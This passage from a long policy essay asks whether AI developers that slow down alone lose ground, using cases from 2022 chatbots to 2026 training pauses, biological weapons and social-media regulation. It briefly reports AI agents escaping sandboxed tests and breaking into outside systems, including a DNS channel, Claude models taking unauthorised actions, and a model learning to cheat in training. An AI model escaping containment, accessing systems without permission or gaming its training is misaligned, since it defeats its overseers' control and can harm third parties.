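They also valued the new reports, which must cover some models that Anthropic uses internally as well as those it has released. Their support was conditional because the company still largely evaluates its own work, and competitors might copy the weaker commitments without the greater openness. They argued that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

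One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought the new policy seemed less safe than the old one. If Anthropic has become less careful, its case for carrying on is weaker. In the earlier example, company A's work carried 10 units of risk and would carry 15 in B's hands, so A's withdrawal did harm if more than two-thirds of the work moved to B. If A is less careful than it thinks and its work carries 14 units, its withdrawal does harm only if more than 93% of the work moves. A developer that cuts its safeguards to keep up with careless rivals becomes more like them, which weakens its reason for staying in the race.

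### What the policies reveal about motives

Anthropic's published reasoning shows what the company is prepared to say in public and what it has left itself free to do, but not why it changed its mind. Executives could have written the paragraph about "the weakest protections" because they sincerely feared careless rivals, because they wanted to escape an expensive promise, or for both reasons. One LessWrong commenter objected that the discussion had largely ignored how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain financially from a stock market listing. That financial interest is a good reason to check their argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

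Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 is one example, and the effort each company puts into supporting or resisting regulation is another. If a company lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause and published a careful comparison that outsiders could check, that would also better show how it uses the argument than the clause does.

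Whatever the motives behind the clauses, they are relevant to the carelessness step, because in them several developers say that their precautions may depend on those of other companies. The volunteers in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han similarly tended to copy their competitors. A company may therefore give its rivals a reason to lower their safeguards if it lowers its own, but not if it keeps them high.

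## What happened when a company or a state held back alone

Some companies, and at least one government, have held back while others were free to carry on. These cases test the argument more directly than safety policies, which only set out what a company might do about a careless rival. In each case, it matters what the company or government gave up, who took it up and how fast, whether those others were less careful, and what would probably have happened anyway. The last question never has a certain answer, because nobody can observe, for example, how 2022 would have gone if Google's chatbot had already been on the market.

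### Chatbots in 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google and Anthropic already had working chatbots that the general public could not use. Google had demonstrated its LaMDA system in May 2021, and in the autumn of 2022 it was letting small groups try a restricted version. Its managers told staff that Google had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave false answers. Anthropic did not want to speed up the race to develop AI. It wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

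ChatGPT had a million users within five days and, by one widely quoted estimate, 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Google and Anthropic had lost first place in this new market by holding back. Google hurried out a competitor, Bard, and opened it to the public in March, the same month Anthropic released Claude.

They recovered. By the end of October 2026 Anthropic had the top-ranked model and Google was level with OpenAI.

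It is harder to say whether less careful developers had taken over. OpenAI had used human feedback to train ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, and it spent about six months testing its next model, GPT-4, before release. Microsoft was less careful. Its Bing chatbot, built on an early GPT-4, insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, and Microsoft cut the length of conversations ten days after the launch. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release their work. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old user who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that it lacked proper safeguards for children.

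Google also became less cautious. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. The five steps leave out the possibility that a careful developer could respond to losing its position by becoming somewhat less careful.

OpenAI had been selling access to its language models since 2020 and would probably have released a chatbot before long whatever its rivals did. By not releasing Claude in the summer of 2022, Anthropic may have delayed the rush to release chatbots by a few months. But in a trust game, restraint reassures the other player only if they can see it, and OpenAI could not see Anthropic's. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

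### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their facial recognition business. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition on 8 June. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software, which it later extended indefinitely. On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law governing it.

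The companies gave up little business. Microsoft said it had no police customers for facial recognition, and the best-known police user of Amazon's Rekognition was a county sheriff's office in Oregon. Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Rank One already served many police forces and continued to do so.

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, attracted the most attention. It had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without permission. BuzzFeed News analysed leaked records and found that employees of 1,803 public agencies had used or tried its software by February 2020, so it was already spreading quickly four months before the large companies acted. By 2021 Clearview claimed that more than 3,100 American agencies used the software, though the two figures don't count quite the same thing. There is no good evidence that police forces turned to Clearview because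 Amazon had withdrawn.

Clearview was less careful about privacy than the companies that withdrew, and several European regulators fined it. In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid over thefts in Louisiana, after detectives there had relied on a mistaken Clearview match. Reid spent six days in jail before the detectives admitted the mistake. It is harder to call the other suppliers less careful. NEC and Idemia regularly submitted their software to the US government's accuracy tests, which Amazon had not done with Rekognition, so a police force that chose NEC over Amazon might have got a better-tested product.

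Rekognition was also cheap, costing the Oregon sheriff's office only a few dollars a month. If Amazon had kept selling it, many small police forces that never bought a specialist system might have started using facial recognition. The moratorium may therefore have reduced total use even though no competitor joined it.

### Military work

Displacement is much clearer in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google joined it in 2017. After thousands of employees protested, the company announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract the following March, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. By the end of 2019, reporters had named Anduril and Palantir among the companies working on Maven. In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven.

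Google's exit therefore did not stop the project. Palantir and Anduril were keener on military work, but that doesn't make them careless, and the Pentagon wrote the rules on how soldiers could use Maven, whoever supplied the software. Google lost the chance to insist on its own limits. The money hardly mattered to a company with more than $100 billion in annual revenue. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons, explaining that democracies should lead in AI development, which is also part of the argument as applied to states.

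Anthropic tried to keep its limits while still working with the military. It had supplied Claude to the Defense Department but would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

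Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. It said its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, which Anthropic had refused and xAI had already accepted. Whether OpenAI was less careful depends on how much protection its other terms add to existing law, and critics doubted that they added much. On 1 September, Fortune reported that the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

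Signing a replacement is quicker than installing one. Seven months after the dispute began, the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems.

Besides ending a sale, the designation brought measures that, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), required federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barred military contractors from doing even unrelated business with it. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck these measures down but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. Huamani reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably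 feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed.

The government, which was also a customer, punished Anthropic for its restraint, whereas people who warn against restraint usually expect competitors to do so. Such punishment could deter other companies from setting limits even where no rival is close behind. Yet Anthropic kept its overall position. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the weekend after the break, and in November the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record.

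### Claude Mythos and a nine-week head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Axios reported that the model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Only a closed network of partners could use it, according to dig.watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

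The restriction was short. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 28 May Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would offer models with similar abilities to everyone within weeks. On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, which has built-in protections against cyber misuse. Mythos 5, which runs without those protections, went only to selected partners. According to a notice that Willison reproduced, Anthropic suspended both models three days later to comply with US export controls and restored them on 1 July. Because the government required this second interruption, it is not evidence about voluntary restraint.

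Anthropic gave up nine weeks of sales, but it could go on using the model for its own research. Delaying sales in this way shrinks a developer's lead much less than stopping research does. Chinese developers also could not have used those nine weeks to catch up, if the forecast that they would need about 11 months to match Mythos Preview was roughly right.

OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest American competitor, later did something similar. On 7 August it said that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and slowed the model's release. On 1 September it announced that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, or it may have made the same choice because it faced the same problem. Its own safety framework already required stronger safeguards for such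 a model.

An immediate public release would have given attackers and defenders Mythos at the same time. Holding it back gave defenders a head start, but that helps only if they use it to fix software, and the number of serious attacks it prevented is unknown. The case is still evidence against the claim that less careful developers step in when a careful one holds back, because there is no sign that one released an equally capable model during the nine-week gap.

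### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any development for safety reasons.

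OpenAI continued much of its work, including other research, customer products and smaller training runs. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. The new monitoring requires ongoing extra computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the amount used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI also acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how long the delays were.

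In its first public response, on 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this reversed the companies' roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious in public.

But Anthropic had also paused some of its work. At the end of August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It had also stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that most of this work had since resumed and that neither company was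 stopping development.

For a few weeks, two leading competitors were partly holding back at the same time without an agreement, because each had found a serious fault in its own work. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to the yellow flag in a Formula One race, which requires every driver to slow down and forbids overtaking. Siegler acknowledged that no rule forbade the companies from overtaking each other.

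That makes OpenAI's pause a weak test of the argument. A developer whose agents are attacking other companies has strong reasons to stop and repair its systems, whatever its rivals are doing. Forlini reported that OpenAI's safety framework had also committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level, until it had better safeguards. Still, the pause shows that a leading company can reduce training for several weeks without losing its place. OpenAI was only three points behind Anthropic at the end of October, even after a second pause.

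OpenAI paused a second time because its first repairs had not been enough. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company stopped running its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had warned in August that people would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge of their civilisation (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The September escape supports the narrower point that two weeks gave OpenAI only part of the security it wanted.

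### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Unlike the summer's pauses, this one did not follow an incident, and Amodei said the purpose was to hold the company to a higher standard. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also took more than 100 technical staff off pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models, and moved them to projects such as alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. Anthropic also adopted the 14-day waiting period for new frontier models.

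Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead. By the forecast described earlier, however, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will grow if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

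Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. After OpenAI's first pause, Heath (2026) had written in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that it was hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if OpenAI's shares had been publicly traded. One day's trading can't show that Anthropic's shareholders liked the delay, since other news moves prices and the company had been listed for less than two weeks. But the rise does count against the idea that any pause will make investors sell.

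OpenAI responded the same day but did not announce a delay of its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

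On 5 December, five days after the announcement, it was too early to know whether anyone would take advantage of Anthropic's delay or copy it. The useful evidence will be whether competitors start large training runs before January, whether they adopt waiting periods, and whether Anthropic keeps to its own waiting period if it falls behind.

### The United States gives up biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best-known example of a state holding back while its rival broke its word. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and limited American work to defence. The United States destroyed its stockpile without waiting for the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly built a much larger programme over the next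 few years. A new organisation, Biopreparat, ran part of it under the cover of civilian research, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

The Soviet expansion followed American restraint, but the historical evidence points mostly to other causes. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the most detailed history, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas described how the biologist Yury Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders in the early 1970s that the new techniques of genetic engineering had military uses. Soviet biology had fallen behind after decades of political interference, and a secret weapons programme gave scientists a way to get money and equipment.

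Many Soviet officials also did not believe the United States had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that they took Nixon's announcement for a cover story. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the United States had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of secret American weapons work. If that is right, the Soviet Union was partly racing against a programme that did not exist. Restraint that Moscow could have checked might have worked better, though the scientists would still have had their own reasons for wanting the money.

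The programme also didn't give the Soviet Union an advantage it could use. It produced large quantities of anthrax, plague and smallpox, which could have killed enormous numbers of people. But a government cannot openly threaten anyone with weapons it denies having, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's study of Nixon's decision, shows that American officials considered biological weapons unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a nuclear power. They also worried that further American research would help poorer countries build their own.

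The known victims of the Soviet programme were Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had signed an agreement to give up such weapons, but there were no inspections and it carried on. The carelessness step therefore holds here, but the position step does not, because the United States lost nothing it needed. This offers little reassurance to an American government that expects AI to be militarily decisive, since Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers thought the country could do without.

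### Do visible precautions pull rivals upward?

Amodei believes that a race to the top can spread restraint from one company to others. The main example in the November essay is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

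This is first-hand testimony, but it comes from someone with an interest in the conclusion, who names neither the companies nor the practices. Some outside evidence suggests that staff have this kind of power. OpenAI lost several senior safety staff around the time of its first pause, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

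In one well-documented case, OpenAI's openness improved a competitor's safety work. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents in which Claude had reached real systems. Anthropic confirmed that the disclosure had prompted the search. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might have kept relying on a single layer of protection in tests run by outside organisations.

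In other examples, a common cause could explain why companies acted alike. Thirteen organisations published safety frameworks within about two years of Anthropic's first one, but governments had also asked for them, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write them. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited facial recognition in the same week, when protesters were pressing all three. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after incidents of their own. In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) thought the two were competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

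Customers can also push a company away from caution. On 1 September, the day OpenAI announced tighter limits for Astra, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos that interrupted users less. It said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) attributes the change to complaints about refusals. If Anthropic removed only false alarms, the models are more useful and no less safe, but the figures don't show how many dangerous requests now get through. Either way, OpenAI's visible caution did not stop Anthropic from making a commercially attractive change.

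The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the strategy as a whole. He argues that Anthropic has to be at the front to have its full influence on other developers' safety practices, but that being there makes them develop AI faster. Amodei acknowledges the tension. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the safety standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate" and concluded that competing on both safety and capability was a bad trade-off, especially as Amodei thinks a company can also lead on safety from second place. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices but also try to match that speed, the total risk could rise.

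A race to the top also works only on companies that compete for the same recruits, customers and goodwill. It seems to have worked between IBM and Microsoft, and between OpenAI and Anthropic. It had no visible effect on Clearview AI, whose business depended on doing what larger companies would not, or on Biopreparat. The argument against slowing down is mainly about developers like these, who have the least to lose by being careless. So the race to the top is a better answer to the company version of the argument than to the state or misuse version.

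### The cases compared

| Case | What the careful side gave up | Who took it up, and how soon | Were they less careful? | What would probably have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic chatbots, 2022 | First place in a new market | OpenAI, within months | Mixed | The rush starts a few months sooner |
| Facial recognition, 2020 | A few police customers | Existing suppliers carried on | Clearview yes, others not clearly | More police forces use cheap software |
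| Google and Maven, 2018 | A small contract | Palantir, Anduril and others, within about a year | Not clearly | The project goes ahead with Google |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | A government customer | OpenAI, within hours | Disputed | Claude used without Anthropic's two limits |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Nine weeks of public sales | Nobody visible | Does not apply | Attackers get the model sooner |
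| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Weeks of some training | No clear gain by anyone | Does not apply | Probably more escapes |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | At least six weeks before pretraining | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Pretraining starts in November |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | A weapon it thought it didn't need | The Soviet Union, within a few years | Yes | The Soviet programme probably grows anyway |

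People are more likely to remember cases in which a rival did something dramatic, such as ChatGPT's success and the Soviet deception. When a company holds back and nothing happens, there is little to report, and often nobody outside knows. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to cheat, and in April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It described both in a blog post at the end of August. A collection of famous examples will therefore overstate how much a developer or state usually loses by holding back.

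Secrecy can also hide cases where restraint failed. Western governments learned the full scale of the Soviet programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, about 15 years after the expansion began. A rival exploiting someone's restraint today could be equally hard to detect. Companies also mostly give up things they can do without, such as IBM's facial recognition business. None of the cases involves a developer that gave up a clear lead in a technology it believed would decide the future, which is the choice the argument is about.

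## The argument that AI is repeating the social media mistake

People who want rules for AI often cite social media as a warning, and they draw three easily confused lessons from it. The first is that governments acted too late, after the companies had grown powerful. The second is that any platform that held back was at a disadvantage in the competition for users' attention. The third is that the companies' voluntary promises failed.

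Only the lesson about competition directly addresses whether a careful developer loses by slowing down alone. If that lesson is right, it supports the position and displacement steps of the argument. The lessons about late rules and broken promises are about how to restrain everyone, and people who draw them reject the fifth step, that there is no joint option. For example, a senator who thinks Congress should have regulated Facebook in 2010 isn't claiming that Facebook should have held back on its own.

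### Rules that came too late

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opened a hearing on AI in May 2023 by admitting that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he wanted Congress to act on AI before the dangers became real. He also said he wanted to avoid repeating the mistake of Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Senator Richard Durbin said that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without attention, and that the Senate's purpose was to slow things down.

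Republicans drew the same lesson. PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who told a hearing that September that Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world". In August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 states and territories wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flirted with children. Their national association, NAAG (2025), published the letter, in which they blamed the harm from social media partly on government watchdogs who "did not do their job fast enough". They also wished the companies success in the race for AI dominance. They wanted limits on how companies treat children rather than slower AI development.

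Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, thinks AI companies deliberately delay regulation. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he recalled the belief at the time of the Arab Spring that unregulated social media would bring freedom and democracy. He said the platforms had since spent heavily on lobbying against regulation. He accused AI companies of following the same "playbook" of developing a technology faster than governments can react while also slowing governments down.

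Some AI executives have asked for regulation. At the 2023 hearing, Sam Altman suggested that the government license and test the most capable models. Tristan Harris (2024) of the Center for Humane Technology wrote in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media* that AI executives routinely follow such requests with intense lobbying that helps produce gridlock. He proposed making companies pay for the harm their products cause.

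The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier made a more detailed comparison. In *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), they traced the damage from social media to five attributes that AI shares:

- Advertising rewards a platform for holding people's attention. A chatbot could recommend a product because the manufacturer had paid, and users would find that harder to spot than an advertisement beside search results.
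- Surveillance makes advertising more precise. A personal assistant would need to know even more about its user than a platform does.
- Virality spreads outrage and falsehood quickly, and AI makes both cheaper to produce.
- Lock-in keeps people on a platform they dislike because their friends and photographs are there. People may stay with an assistant because it knows them.
- Monopolization lets a few companies treat their users badly and use their wealth to block new laws.

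Sanders and Schneier wrote that the biggest mistake with social media was leaving it unregulated, and they thought there was still time to avoid repeating it with AI. Their worry about advertising was well founded. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, though it promised to label them and keep them from influencing answers. The evidence of monopoly is less clear. The states now suing OpenAI put ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market at nearly half, but Anthropic and Google have models about as capable as OpenAI's.

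One of Sanders and Schneier's remedies conflicts with the lesson about competition. They described competition law as the government's greatest source of leverage over technology companies, since customers can leave a bad company only if it has rivals. But when a careful developer has more rivals, more companies can overtake it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. A government that wanted both competition and caution would have to make all the rivals follow the same safety rules.

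### The comparison reaches the courts

In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled claims by 48 states that its platforms had harmed children. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and add protections such as default time limits (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*).

Seven weeks later, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, the kind of law states had used against Meta. The states alleged that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42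 who took action against Meta in 2023 (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

States have sued sooner this time. Facebook was 19 years old when the large group of states sued Meta. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. But the suits by the eight states concern conversations with users, and a company could fix every problem alleged in them without slowing its development of more capable models.

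### Could lawmakers have known what to do?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, rejects the lesson about late rules. *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* gives three reasons. First, people disagree about what a better online world would be. Some want platforms to remove more harmful posts, and others want them to remove fewer. Second, even people who share a goal disagree about how to reach it, which is why Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Third, rules that do pass can backfire. A law against online sex trafficking can put sex workers in danger, and compulsory age checks threaten everyone's privacy.

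ITIF doubts that lawmakers could have agreed on the best rules for social media 20 years ago, when they knew much less, since they still can't agree today. It also warns that regulating AI too early would be very expensive while the United States is losing ground to China. This applies the argument against slowing down to a whole country's rules, but ITIF doesn't estimate how much ground the United States would lose because of them.

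Harris's own history partly supports ITIF's argument. He told a TED audience that the consequences of the platforms' business model were obvious to him in 2017. By then Facebook was 13 years old and had about two billion users, so even a law passed that year would have come after the company had grown powerful.

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): by the time people know what a new technology will do, it has become hard to change. Social media followed this pattern. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought in 2015 that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. The parties agreed, but they saw little reason to regulate. By the time both wanted to change Section 230, Democrats hoped to make platforms remove more harmful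 content, while Republicans hoped to stop them removing conservative opinions.

ITIF's objection is strongest against detailed content rules, which depend on knowing what people will post and which posts do harm. It is weaker against requirements to test a product, report accidents or pay for damage, because lawmakers can write these without predicting what will go wrong. ITIF also concedes that Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago, so lawmakers could have adopted at least one useful rule earlier.

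### Social media was never wholly unregulated

Platforms have always operated under some laws, including Section 230, which governs who is liable for what users post. Since 2000, websites in the United States have needed parents' permission to collect personal data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking its privacy promises. The European Union's general privacy law took effect in 2018, and its Digital Services Act later required the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and submit to independent audits. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) point out that European rules also make companies explain how their algorithms recommend content. Carozza and Nossel both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts.

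The more accurate complaint is that American law gave social media platforms broad protection from lawsuits and required little in return. AI companies may not get the same protection. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely expect Section 230 not to cover chatbots, since the company's own model produces the words. If a careless rival has to pay for the harm it causes, it gains less by skipping precautions, and a careful company loses less by taking them, at least if a court can reach the rival.

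Winning such a case may still be hard. CSIS noted in 2023 that American law defined software liability poorly, and many disputes were handled through licence agreements, private contracts and out-of-court settlements instead. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the woman behind the wheel, not the company.

The size of the harm from social media is also in dispute. Harris blames the platforms for the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime. But a committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to stay off Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election and found that their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile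 to about the 52nd. Those volunteers left a network that their friends stayed on. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) compared American colleges before and after Facebook's arrival and found that it worsened students' mental health, so the effect on a whole group may differ from the effect on one person who leaves. In 2026 the states gained support from verdicts in California and New Mexico. *Big Tech Won't Protect Our Kids*, from Blackburn's Senate office, describes the verdicts as findings that companies designed their platforms to addict children. The trials concerned particular companies' conduct and did not measure the average effect on teenagers.

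If social media turns out to have done little harm, it is a poor example of the damage that late regulation can cause. That finding would not be evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### The race for attention

Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019 that platforms were in a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". People have limited attention, and a platform that sells advertising earns more when it gets more of that attention. Companies therefore added features that made their products harder to put down. Pulling down a feed to refresh it works like a slot machine, and a feed that never ends gives no cue to stop. Follower counts and likes made people want attention from each other. Companies then competed to build the algorithm that could best predict what would keep a person watching. A YouTube executive said that recommendations drove 70%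 of the site's traffic.

A platform might not want to give up a feature like autoplay alone. Suppose a user spends 50 minutes a day on each of two platforms, and each platform's income is proportional to those minutes. One platform turns off autoplay, and the user's time there falls to 40 minutes. If the other ten minutes go to its rival, the careful platform has lost a fifth of its income and the user is no better off. If the user spends them asleep, the platform still loses the money, but its restraint has worked because none of the time moved to the rival.

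In *The Narrow Path* (2025), an edited version of his TED talk, Harris applied the same reasoning to AI. Developers tell themselves that if they don't build it, someone else will, and he compared this to the platforms' race for engagement. He concluded that AI developers should coordinate. He argued that a path can be difficult to leave without being inevitable, and that people who believe in inevitability stop looking for a way out. He also said that OpenAI openly refuses to hold back dangerous capabilities if its rivals don't. That overstates OpenAI's policy, which allows the company to adjust its safeguards only under several conditions.

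Harris's testimony explains the incentive well, but it gives no example of a platform that held back and lost ground to competitors. It is better evidence that companies had a reason to fear restraint than that restraint hurt the companies that tried it.

The platforms worry about competitors. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026) reports that Meta will pay the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, which gives the states a financial reason to pressure Meta's rivals. According to Levy, OpenAI answered the October lawsuits by asking for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Any company facing a restriction would like its competitors to share it, so these positions don't show how many users either company would lose by acting alone.

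One reason to doubt that the race for attention is a good model of the race to build AI is that AI companies have so far relied more on subscriptions than on advertising. A subscriber who uses a chatbot less pays the same fee and costs less to serve, so a reminder to take a break is cheaper for ChatGPT than for Instagram. Advertising in chatbots will weaken this difference.

The prize in AI also differs from the one in social media, where platforms competed for shares of a market that would still be there the following year. A speaker on a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology described AI companies as racing to reach artificial general intelligence first and dominate everyone else. A company that believes this may think lawsuits, energy prices and even teenage suicides matter less than losing the race. Han and colleagues found in their model that unsafe development is most advantageous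 when one large prize is close. If a decisive prize exists, or companies only believe it does, holding back seems a greater sacrifice to an AI developer than it did to any platform.

### What happened to voluntary promises

Google bought Harris's company in 2011, and he spent years trying to change Google from the inside. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that he failed because companies "don't have the right incentive to change", and that only pressure from governments, shareholders, advertisers and the media had worked. Blumenthal complained in 2023 that many platforms had done too little voluntarily.

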